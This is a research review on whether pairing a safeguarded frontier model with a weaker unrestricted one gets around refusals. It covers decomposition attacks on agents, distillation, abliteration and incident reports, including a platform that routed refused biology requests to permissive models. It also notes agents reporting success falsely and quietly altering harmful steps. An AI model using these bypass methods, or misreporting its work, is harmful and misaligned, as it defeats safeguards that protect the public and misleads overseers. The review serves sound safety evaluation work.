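Kaunismaa and colleagues measured only the text that a model produced, not what a person could do with it. Nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory, which was unavoidable for the restricted tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers must not let anyone carry out plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and have to rely on indirect measures. That study did include human users, however, with 527 non-specialists writing plans and 67 specialists grading them.

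Researchers could improve the evaluation without carrying out anything dangerous. Chemists could follow the original and trained models' instructions for harmless tasks of similar difficulty and compare how often each model's instructions work. Researchers could also use more than one grading model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, cross-checks judges from five model families and calibrates the results with three experts.

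### Later evidence and newer open models

No independent replication of the chemistry result appears to have been published by late 2026. The researchers withheld sensitive details, including the exact tasks and rubrics, which was responsible but makes the experiment harder to repeat.

The closest later work, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), concerns cybersecurity. It warned that a model trained on many harmless coding and defensive security answers might learn skills that also help with attacks. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and OpenAI calls it adversarial when someone does it without permission.

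OpenAI also ran an internal study with two copies of the same student model. One learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, which users normally can't see, and the other from what users do see, such as final answers and summaries of the reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks at first. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that after further training, this student kept its lead only at the largest computing budget tested, while the other did better with less computing.

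This supports the broader idea that the kind of output a student learns from affects which risky skills it acquires. The comparison between the students measures what hidden reasoning adds, whereas Kaunismaa and colleagues compared training on ordinary answers with no such training, so this isn't a replication of their work. Their method didn't need the teacher's hidden reasoning, so protecting that reasoning alone would not prevent what they did.

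Unauthorised distillation already happens on a large scale, if OpenAI's account is right. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that had begun by the first week of July and tried to extract protected reasoning. OKDIARIO reported that by November the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These figures show that people try to collect frontier outputs in bulk, but not that they want to build weapons, since copying a competitor's general abilities is a sufficient motive.

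A developer with that motive could still produce the same combination by accident. If the developer trains a general-purpose open model on a frontier model's answers and releases the weights, the open model may already have some of the gain that Kaunismaa and colleagues created deliberately. An attacker would then only need to remove its refusals.

The models in the chemistry study are also old. Moonshot AI claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 matches the frontier in some categories but trails the best closed models overall, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A current open model might well outscore Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the eight tasks before any extra training, and the performance gap recovered would then be invalid with Sonnet as the reference. Measuring how much today's frontier models could add would require repeating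 the experiment with a current open model, a current teacher and a reference model that outperforms the open model both before and after training.

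## Agents given a harmful task in separate steps

The models in the studies so far produced text, code, images or answers that an attacker would still have had to use. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by changing a database or sending a message, so it can carry out a harmful task itself. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether agents that refuse a harmful task will complete it when given one step at a time. The same agent gets every step, so the study tests splitting rather than pairing, but the results bear on what a pair of agents could do.

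Their benchmark, DecompBench, first appeared in June 2026 with 250 tasks and three agents. A later revision has 253 tasks and seven agents.

### Tasks designed for splitting

The tasks take place in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, cloud storage and a chat service. They fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 templates by hand, each setting out the steps of an attack and how those steps depend on each other. They filled in the templates with actions that the workplace software allows, had GPT-4o turn the results into written instructions, and checked every task themselves.

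The tasks had to meet four criteria. The task as a whole must be harmful and require several steps that build on each other. Each step must look harmless on its own. The whole task must also be too hard for a weak model that doesn't refuse requests, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split it.

The agents receive steps written by GPT-4o, not the steps from the templates. GPT-4o receives only the harmful task and a description of the workplace, and splits each task into six steps on average. Three safety classifiers each labelled about 97% of the resulting 1,522 steps harmless. But because each task has several steps, 15% to 19% of the tasks would contain at least one flagged step if the flagged steps were spread at random, so the third criterion probably doesn't hold for every task.

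Each agent received every task both as a single prompt and as a series of steps in order, with a new conversation for each step. In the step-by-step version, only the files and other changes the agent had left in the workplace carried over from one step to the next.

Checkpoints then determined whether the attack had worked. Most tested for a specific change in the workplace, while a language model judged qualities such as whether a document was convincing. Suppose the forbidden task is an office prank. The agent must book the only meeting room for a week, invite all the staff to a meeting that doesn't exist, and make the invitation sound plausible. An agent that books the room and writes a plausible invitation, but sends it to only half the staff, passes two of the three checkpoints without completing the task. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a failure as a refusal if the agent explicitly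 declined the whole task or any one step, and as a capability failure otherwise.

### Fewer refusals and more completed tasks

The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. The last column is what remains after subtracting completed and refused tasks. Figures with error margins are averages over three runs, and the others come from a single run. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are open-weight models.

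| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Failed without refusing, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 ± 5.1 | 5.7 ± 0.6 | 0 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 ± 2.3 | 6.2 ± 3.2 | 0 | 68.1 ± 1.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
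| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 ± 2.9 | 1.8 ± 2.2 | 15.7 ± 1.0 | 32.0 ± 3.8 | 66.1 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the tasks were split into steps. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. These changes are far too large to be due to chance, even for the agents with only one run.

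Qwen3-Coder is the exception. It refused only about a quarter of the tasks when given them whole, and completed 21% of those it attempted. If splitting had only removed refusals and its success rate had stayed the same, it would have completed about 20% of the split tasks, but it completed 32%. Most of its gain therefore seems to come from the steps being easier to carry out, although the tasks it had refused may also have been easier than the rest.

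This differs from Brown and colleagues' biology questions, where splitting the questions lowered the score of a model willing to answer them. A likely reason is that an agent with a long task has to make a plan and keep to it, and here GPT-4o had already made the plan.

The gain from splitting also depends on the choice of tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier set of 365 tasks that also comes in whole and split versions. Splitting raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 32.6% to 48.5% and Claude Haiku's from 31.8% to 44.7%, much smaller gains than the 68 points both agents gained on DecompBench. Both agents refused only about half of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk, so splitting had fewer refusals to prevent, and they still refused about a fifth to a quarter of the split ones. DecompBench's tasks were designed for splitting, so its results don't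 show how much splitting helps on harmful tasks in general.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) also found that agents succeeded more often at harmful tasks when given the steps in separate sessions. Across nine models and two tasks, average success rose from 18.7% to 37.4%, though two of the models showed no meaningful gain.

### Where the split tasks failed

Among the six agents that refused most of the whole tasks, refusals account for only 12% to 32% of failures on split tasks. In the other failures, the agent attempted the task but didn't produce the required result. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted these failures by cause, and no cause made up more than 30% for any agent. The most common cause for four of the seven agents was using a service incorrectly, for instance by sending a database a command with a mistyped column name.

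In 57% of GPT-5-mini's capability failures, the first error came in the last third of the steps. In one case, it misread a colleague's reply and passed the wrong value on to every later step, while reporting success throughout. A person checking the result of each step could have caught this and asked again, but the test used a fixed list of steps with nobody checking. A more attentive attacker might well do better than the results in the table.

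The reason the newest agents did worse is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more steps than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, but this explains only part of the gap. Of the tasks they didn't refuse, Sol completed 58% and Opus 50%, compared with 72% for GPT-5-mini and 73% for Haiku. The two newer models are more capable, so they are unlikely to be worse at operating a database.

Some of these failures may not have been mistakes. Every failure without an explicit refusal counts as a capability failure, so an agent that quietly did something safer than it was asked would be counted the same way as one that mistyped a command. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour in a system where GPT-5 plans a task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries it out. GPT-5 sometimes rewrote a harmful instruction into a safe one or stopped before a step that couldn't be undone.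 But it did so only when it handed over larger pieces of the task, so the result is only loosely comparable to DecompBench, which uses small steps. Reading a sample of the failed runs by Sol and Opus would show whether their failures were errors or a mild form of refusal.

The simulated workplace probably also makes success easier than it would be for an outsider, because the agents start with access to its systems. Their position is closer to that of a dishonest employee or an intruder who has already got in. Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture all the constraints on a real attacker.

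### A weak model without refusals

The control most relevant to pairing is Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, with its refusals removed by abliteration. Kothamasu and colleagues gave it the whole tasks to check the fourth criterion. It refused none, completed none, and passed only about 6% of the checkpoints.

This is direct evidence for one premise of the pairing argument, that a compliant model is of little use to an attacker if it isn't capable enough. It also agrees with the measurement cited by Young. But the small model's complete lack of success doesn't show which abilities it lacked. It may have understood the tasks but been unable to use the tools. Testing it on harmless tasks of similar length in the same workplace would help show whether that was the problem.

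Kothamasu and colleagues also conclude from the checkpoints that GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku did better on whole tasks than a weaker model that complied fully. The two models passed 11% to 12% of the checkpoints despite refusing about nine tasks in ten. This comparison is doubtful because a model can apparently pass checkpoints on tasks it refuses. Claude Opus 5 refused all but 9 of the 253 whole tasks and completed none, yet it passed 13.7% of the checkpoints. The nine tasks it did not refuse could hardly account for so many.

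It may have done part of the work before refusing. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) found 12 cases in *CyberDualEval*, a benchmark of security tasks, in which two other models produced working results before refusing. Alternatively, some checkpoints may pass even if the agent does nothing, in which case Llama's 6% might not reflect any work either. Running the checkpoints on an untouched workplace would show whether any pass this way.

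The age and size of the model are a more serious limitation. The model is typical in that many of the modified models 10a Labs counted are this small, and Llama models account for about half of those based on Western models. But an attacker can choose a much better one. Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter open model, completed 15.7% of the whole tasks with its original refusals still in place, so the fourth criterion is already not met for that model.

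GLM-5.3 is more capable still. It refused 90% of DecompBench's whole tasks, but Saebo and colleagues saw no refusals from it in 1,290 security requests, many of them risky. One plausible reason is that DecompBench states the harmful aim openly. An attacker could try to remove the remaining refusals, but nobody has reported how many of DecompBench's whole tasks the model would then complete. It completed 7 of the 26 it didn't refuse, but that sample is too small and unusual to extrapolate from.

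### No test of a pair

DecompBench also supports the premise that capable agents will carry out the steps of a task they refuse as a whole. Together with the Llama result, this makes it plausible that a safeguarded agent and an unrestricted one could complete tasks that neither completes alone. Kothamasu and colleagues remark that an attacker might use different models for different steps, but they never combined a safeguarded agent with an unrestricted one, and no unrestricted model carries out a step in their split condition.

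A second model, GPT-4o, splits the tasks into steps. GPT-4o is also safeguarded, but it evidently did not refuse. The results therefore depend on a combination of models, but not on pairing a safeguarded model with a weaker unrestricted one. It is unknown whether a weak unrestricted model could plan the steps as well. If it couldn't, an attacker who relied on it would succeed less often.

A safeguarded planner can also refuse. In the system with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 blocked 5 of 80 harmful tasks when it handed off small steps and 15 when it had to hand off the whole task. All the tasks in that sample had led to an unsafe result at least once before, so these rates are probably lower than for harmful tasks in general. An unrestricted planner would avoid such refusals, though there weren't many on those 80 tasks.

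The most obvious use of an unrestricted agent would be to carry out the steps that the safeguarded agent refuses. The table allows a rough estimate of the gain. If the unrestricted agent carried out every refused step correctly, and the tasks containing those steps then succeeded as often as tasks without a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would rise from 48.2% to about 58%, and GPT-5-mini's from 68.3% to about 72%. For the six agents that refused most whole tasks, the gain over the safeguarded agent doing the split tasks alone would be between 3 and 10 percentage points.

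The benchmark's design nearly guarantees such a small uplift. Its third criterion excludes tasks with a step that stays openly harmful, and those are the tasks where a second model could make a large difference.

The unrestricted model might also be the better one on its own. GLM-5.3 completed 53.0% of split tasks, more than either Sol or Opus, so an attacker who could run it would have had little reason to use those two. GPT-5-mini did 15 points better than GLM-5.3, which might still make it worth adding. Kothamasu and colleagues didn't run their weaker unrestricted model, Llama, on split tasks, so it can't be compared in the same way. Llama might have completed a few with a plan from GPT-4o.

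*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* comes closer to a real pair. It uses an unrestricted 14-billion-parameter model to split harmful requests and combine the answers of other models, including GPT-5.2. But those models only answer questions, and the paper mainly compares them with each other rather than comparing a pair with its better member. Measuring the uplift of a pair of agents would require tasks with at least one step that the safeguarded agent refuses, and a current open model as the unrestricted agent. Each agent alone and both together would need to be given the same list of steps.

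## Reported incidents in which attackers used several models

Attackers have used several models in the same operation, but the reports from Anthropic and Amazon don't establish that anyone has paired a safeguarded model with a weaker unrestricted one as Jones and colleagues did in their tests. The closest case is a platform for biology researchers that sent other models the requests Claude would refuse.

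Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If an attacker switched models because of a refusal, that is good evidence that safeguards were the reason for using two.

| Incident | Models | Was one unrestricted? | Did a refusal prompt the switch? | What each model did |
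|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Claude | No second model named | No switch reported | Claude did most of the work |
| Firewall break-ins | Claude, DeepSeek and others | Unknown | Unknown | Planning, scripts and management, with no breakdown by model |
| Deceptive dating apps | Claude, a small language model and an image model | Unknown | No sign of it | Claude held the conversations, and the others suggested replies and made pictures |
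| Biology research platform | Claude, a competitor's model and others | More permissive than Claude | Yes | Claude wrote software and edited documents, and the others received the refused requests |
| Copying of cybersecurity skills | Claude and another US company's model | Weaker safeguards, in the users' view | Safeguards did | The other model solved problems, and Claude mainly graded the solutions |
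| National surveillance platform | Claude and local models | Unknown | Unknown | Claude built the software, and the local models run inside it |
| Drone swarm | Claude and a small onboard model | Unknown | Unknown | Claude built the software, and the onboard model controls the drones' behaviour |
| Air-defence targeting software | Claude and a self-hosted model | Unknown | Unknown | Claude built the software, and the other model's role is unclear |

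### Splitting the work without a second model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

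The attackers' system divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The attackers also deceived Claude by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. Claude apparently helped divide the work too, which the weak model did in several of the laboratory experiments. An attacker who can deceive the capable model into doing this has less need for a second model.

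Anthropic says the case probably reflects how attackers use other frontier models too. This is an extrapolation, because Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude.

An Iranian operation in the 2026 report also split its work into smaller sessions. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests for tools to spy on people in Iran, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the work was split this way. Kothamasu and colleagues measured a similar effect in their simulated workplace. Anthropic again names no model other than Claude.

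Brown and colleagues give two other real examples of harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests. In January 2025, a man who had asked ChatGPT a series of factual questions set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel. In the other, people used language models at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. Both examples show why judging requests one at a time can be misleading, but neither is evidence that attackers paired models. ChatGPT is the only model mentioned in the Las Vegas case.

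The job applications show how hard it would be to recognise from separate reports that attackers had combined models. Brown and colleagues took their job application example from an OpenAI threat report, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean employment scheme that used Claude. The same people might have used both companies' models, or two groups might have had the same idea.

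### Several models with different jobs

A series of firewall break-ins is a clearer case of one attacker using several models. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used multiple commercial AI services to break into over 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to the Amazon Web Services report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*.

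Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that security researchers found an exposed server holding Claude outputs and prompt histories, along with logs that pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and other commercial providers. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, but the logs don't show that the attacker ran one privately or removed its refusals.

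The Record reports that the attacker used the AI services to write plans, automate scripts and manage the operation. We don't know which model did what, so we can't tell whether the attacker needed more than one. People also use several AI services for ordinary reasons such as price, speed and usage limits.

The outcome suggests that AI helped the attacker reach more targets but not harder ones. The attacker got into several victims' internal account systems and stole password databases. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker moved on when a target had better defences, so if the models did work as a pair, their combined ability still had clear limits.

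In the dating-app case, Anthropic knows much more about how the models divided the work. A China-based company ran over 20 apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 users. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for paid workers who were also on the apps, and a third model produced profile pictures.

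This is nearly the reverse of pairing, because Claude did the central harmful part itself. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in almost all the conversations Anthropic sampled. The company added the other models, and the human workers, for jobs that Claude couldn't do or that a cheaper model could do well enough. Similarly, an operator in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake news, but Claude couldn't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably took Claude's image prompts to other models.

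### Refused requests sent to other models

The biology platform is the best evidence that refusals lead people to combine models. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for high-risk virus research. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve access to AI models. Its developers had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

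Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test to check that requests Claude normally refuses no longer reached it.

Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developers told it was meant to reduce excessive refusals. It also helped edit documents from the virus research. Claude, the safeguarded model, did harmless-looking work on the project while other models received the requests it would have refused, much as in the pairing experiments.

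Anthropic says that the other models were more permissive than Claude, but not that they were weaker, as the threat model requires. If the competitor's model was about as capable as Claude, the researchers could have used it for everything, and combining the two might have provided almost no uplift. Anthropic also doesn't report what the other models answered, so there is no evidence that the combination completed anything that one model couldn't.

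It isn't clear that the project was harmful either. The research could help develop vaccines and treatments or make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic says it doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm. The case is therefore good evidence that people will build a system to get around refusals, but weak evidence of how much such a system can add to an attack.

In a second biology case, a researcher working on a different virus spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says its filters on stronger models forced the researcher to use these, and estimates that they provided mostly clerical help. This counts as a success for the safeguards if the researcher had no other source of help. To count as combining models, the case would also need to involve a stronger model doing the harmless-looking parts of the work, and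 Anthropic found no sign of that.

The third case concerns Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to copy its cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards hindered this, so Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, but it describes the motive for the switch unusually clearly.

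This resembles the method that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested, and the campaign took place before Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.3. But Anthropic doesn't show how much the collected answers improved that model, if at all.

### Systems built with Claude that run on other models

In three further cases, people used Claude to build software that contains or connects to another model. The largest is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes one consultant built it, using Claude in place of a team of engineers. The finished platform runs on local models and can produce a dossier on any phone number.

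The division of work looks like pairing, because the frontier model did the difficult engineering and a local model, which is probably weaker, does the spying. The attacker needs the frontier model only during development, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but did not affect the platform that the intelligence service was already using.

However, the consultant didn't need a second model to get openly harmful work done. Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes dossiers when the consultant asked it to. Anthropic is not entirely consistent about who wrote the dossiers. It says in one passage that the consultant directed Claude to generate them, but elsewhere that Claude only designed the software. An intelligence service also has an obvious reason to keep its data on its own computers, whether or not Claude would refuse to process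 it.

A small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones, in which a small onboard language model would decide when to attack, observe or return. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A drone can't rely on a connection to a commercial AI service, so the team would have needed an onboard model even if Claude had never refused anything.

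Anthropic reports only that a researcher in China ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude and connected the air-defence software to the self-hosted model. The researcher may have used that model because it was unrestricted, or just to operate the software on a closed network.

### Why a provider would rarely see a pair

In the sonnet example, the developer of the model that writes good poetry would see a request for a polite sonnet about the mayor. The insults would exist only on the user's computer, because an open model run privately sends no record to anyone. Even if the developer read every conversation on its service, it would have no reason to suspect that the user was using a second model.

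Even a large study by one provider can show only what people did with that provider's models. Anthropic, for example, based one study of cyber misuse on 832 Claude accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. When both models are commercial, the companies can share information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya, but nobody can give such a tip about a private copy of an open model.

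The cases in which a second model was discovered are probably unusual. The biology platform's developers used Claude to write the code that chose between models, and the drone team used it to build the system around the onboard model. The firewall attacker left files on an exposed server. Someone who asks Claude a few harmless questions and pastes the answers into a local model would not reveal the second model in either of these ways.

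Anthropic's records of what people did after a refusal also don't cover their use of other models. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters, the operator negotiated milder wording. If either operator also took the original request to an open model, Anthropic would have seen only that the requests to Claude stopped.

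A rough calculation shows why an absence of reports is weak evidence that attackers don't combine models. Suppose a provider investigates 40 operations, and a fifth of them also use a private unrestricted model. If the provider notices that second model 5% of the time, it has a 67% chance ($0.99^{40}$) of finding no combined use. If no attackers combined models, it would be certain to find none, which is only about 1.5 times as likely. If the provider noticed the second model half the time, the chance of missing every case would fall to about 1.5%, and finding none would be strong evidence that attackers weren't combining models. The true detection rate is unknown, but it is probably closer to 5% for a model running on someone else's computer.

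The lack of reports doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. Attackers might rarely use pairs of models because one is often enough, as it was for the espionage group and the dating-app company. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, so the share that involved several models is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

Better evidence would probably have to come from the attackers' own computers. Logs like those on the firewall attacker's server could show one model refusing a request and another answering it, as well as what the attacker did with both models' answers.

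## When the combination is more dangerous than either model

Incident reports rarely identify both models in a pair, so the evidence that pairing adds danger comes mainly from experiments. These experiments differ in what is combined and what counts as success.

| Study | When the models are combined | Who splits the task | Who does the harmful part | Compared with | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
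| Jones and colleagues, code and images | During the task | A person, in advance | Weak model, by editing the frontier model's work | Single models, on whole and split tasks | GPT-4 for code, the researchers for images |
| Jones and colleagues, scripts and messages | During the task | Weak model | Weak model, using the frontier model's solutions as examples | Single models, on whole and split tasks | GPT-4 |
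| Glukhov and colleagues | During the task | Small model | Small model, by choosing an answer | The small model's earlier belief, and a jailbreak | Change in belief in the right answer |
| Brown and colleagues | During the task | Weak model | Weak model, by choosing an answer | The weak model alone, and several jailbreaks | An answer key set by models |
| Kaunismaa and colleagues | During training | Nobody | Open model, after training | The open model before training, or trained on its own answers or textbooks | A jailbroken model that compares answers |
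| Kothamasu and colleagues | No safeguarded and unrestricted pair | GPT-4o | The tested agent, which carries out every step | The same agent given the whole task | Automatic checks and a language model |

A gain of ten points therefore means something different in each study. But whenever a safeguarded model and an unrestricted model are combined, the unrestricted one finishes the task, so we can work out in general when the combination should help.

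### Conditions for a gain

Take a set of tasks that the safeguarded model always refuses, so that its success rate alone is zero. Let $w$ be the unrestricted model's success rate alone. On the tasks it fails, let $h$ be the chance that the safeguarded model supplies the missing hard part, and $c$ the chance that the unrestricted model can then finish. Pairing can also do damage, for example when a misleading answer replaces a correct guess, so let $b$ be the chance that it spoils a task the unrestricted model would have completed alone. The uplift of the pair is

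$$U = (1-w)\,h\,c - w\,b.$$

Suppose the unrestricted model completes 20 out of 100 tasks alone. The safeguarded model supplies the hard part for 40 of the other 80, and the unrestricted model then completes 20 of those 40. If the pair still completes the original 20 tasks, the success rate rises from 20% to 40%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If a web search could have replaced the safeguarded model's help in 12 of the 20 new successes, the safeguarded model adds only 8 points to what the attacker could already do.

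Combining the models produces a large gain only if the unrestricted model fails at the task alone, the hard part of the task is harmless in isolation, and the unrestricted model can use the answer to that part. The gain counts as marginal risk only if the answer is also hard to find elsewhere. These factors multiply, so the gain is small if any one of them is close to zero.

### Harmless pieces that the model still refuses

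In Brown and colleagues' biology experiment, the weak model wrote subquestions that were meant to look harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, compared with 1% and 3% of the original questions when asked directly. How well the weak and safeguarded models did together correlated strongly with the share of subquestions that the safeguarded model answered.

The agents in Kothamasu and colleagues' simulated workplace refused far fewer of the split tasks, but those tasks were designed to be split. Even in these tasks, a step that was neutral in outline could become openly harmful once its target was specified.

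Some tasks have no useful harmless part. Suppose the hard part of the insulting sonnet is the insult rather than the metre, because the insult must be a clever pun on the mayor's record. The safeguarded model refuses to write the pun and the unrestricted one isn't capable of writing it, so getting a polite sonnet from the safeguarded model doesn't help.

On the other hand, the stronger model's contribution can be ordinary. Jones and colleagues point out that a model that was good only at explaining information might still enable misuse, for instance by summarizing complicated server logs for a weaker model.

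The gain in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment shrank as the training material became less closely related to the restricted tasks, so an attacker who reduces refusals by moving further from the harmful subject also gets less help.

Refusing questions in nearby fields can severely hinder honest users and still fail. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested one experimental filter that refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, but training on the harmless answers it allowed still produced a similar gain.

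### A partner that can use the answer

The weak model has to be capable enough to pick out and use the relevant parts of the safeguarded model's answer. The smallest Llama 2 model gained much less than the largest when both were given the same programs written by Claude, and the smallest open model in the chemistry experiment recovered the smallest share of the gap.

How someone removed the model's refusals also matters. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares two ways of weakening refusals in six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One method lowered performance on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following by an average of 2.2%, and the other by 13.4%.

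The skills that a partner needs can decline more than the averages do. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.9% on an instruction-following test before the change. One method left this score almost unchanged, and the other cut it to 30.9%. Halloran also had the models summarize long conversations, which is fairly similar to combining several answers from another model. The original Llama model made factual errors in 54.7% of its summaries. One method lowered this rate to 43.3%, and the other raised it to 96.7%.

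Halloran tested the models individually, so these results don't show how well they would work in a pair. But the results suggest that an unrestricted model can keep nearly all of its ability to use a partner's work. A tester who chooses a badly damaged copy as the weak model could conclude that pairing fails when it would succeed with another copy of the same model.

### What the attacker could have found elsewhere

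None of the pairing experiments compared the pair with a weak model that could search the web. This is a serious gap, because the harmless part of a task is often the kind of thing people publish.

In Jones and colleagues' code experiment, the frontier model wrote ordinary programs at the level of an advanced programming class. An attacker might have found a similar program in a public code repository and asked the weak model to add the flaw. Likewise, the attacker could replace a generated picture of yoga on a beach with a photograph. Replacing the unrealistic scenes would be harder, so the uplift on those scenes is better evidence that the frontier model contributed something the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere, even though the uplift on yoga was larger.

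Kaunismaa and colleagues' textbook baseline came closest to testing this condition, but training on textbooks is a poor substitute for searching the web for a specific fact.

Whether an answer is "easily found" also depends on the person. An expert may find the right paper in minutes, while a novice may not know the search terms. A frontier model can adapt its answer to the question and explain it at the novice's level, which helps even if every fact is public. A fair comparison would give one group of attackers the frontier model and another group no access to it, allow both the same time, and count how many tasks each group completes.

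### Tasks that the weak model can already do

Brown and colleagues excluded most of the questions that a safeguarded model refused, because they required that the weak model fail alone. Strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 candidate biology questions, and the safeguarded model refused 1,227 of these. Dropping the questions that weak open models got right in at least two of five attempts, along with a few near-duplicates, left 50.

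This stage removed about 96% of the refused questions. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but random guessing would have removed at most about 60% of the questions. An attacker could therefore have got the right answer fairly often from a weak open model for most of the questions the safeguarded model refused.

Fraud may meet this condition even less often, since it usually takes less specialist knowledge. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for help with romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed the tests with law enforcement and policy experts.

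Each test used 12 fixed prompts, which either stated the criminal aim or sounded harmless. GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1, for a refusal, to 6, for a tool that could carry out the task almost by itself. With the harmless-sounding prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed had the highest predicted score, at 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. On a separate scale for how useful the information was compared with a web search, the Llama model scored 2.85, again above most of the safeguarded models.

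If a model this small already gives more usable help with fraud than most safeguarded models, combining it with a frontier model may not add much. Larger and newer models showed no clear advantage in these tests, which suggests that whether a model complied mattered more than how capable it was.

The comparison by Mai and colleagues doesn't separate a model's caution from its ability. A safeguarded model can score badly because it is cautious, even if it could write a much better scam than Llama. They tested each model alone, so we don't know what Llama could have done with a frontier model's harmless drafts.

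The scores leave some room for improvement too. A 3 means a draft that still needs work, and a 4 means material ready to use. Only 22.5% of replies from the two models without refusals scored 4 or higher. In Jones and colleagues' code experiment, Mistral 7B and Mixtral had similar success rates alone, but adding Claude 3 Opus gave one of them 25 points of uplift and the other 6. So we can't tell from a success rate of about a quarter whether adding a second model would help.

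A high score also doesn't mean that a fraud would succeed. One reply that scored 4 for usability advised the supposed romance scammer to be honest and not create a fake persona. The information scale refers to web searches, but nobody ran any. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what would be easy to find, and say a direct comparison would strengthen their conclusions.

### Open models that are no longer weak

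The best open models may now be good enough that an attacker does not need to combine them with a safeguarded one. Epoch AI estimates that they lag the best closed models by about four months overall and by six to seven months on cyber tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months.

Brown and colleagues' benchmark is poorly suited to testing this objection. The strong models that had to agree on each answer included two open-weight ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, so the benchmark can't include a question that either of them always gets wrong. This may partly explain why adding GPT-5 to Qwen3-235B gave no uplift. To find out what a frontier model adds to the best open ones, researchers would need questions that those open models fail, with answers checked by experts.

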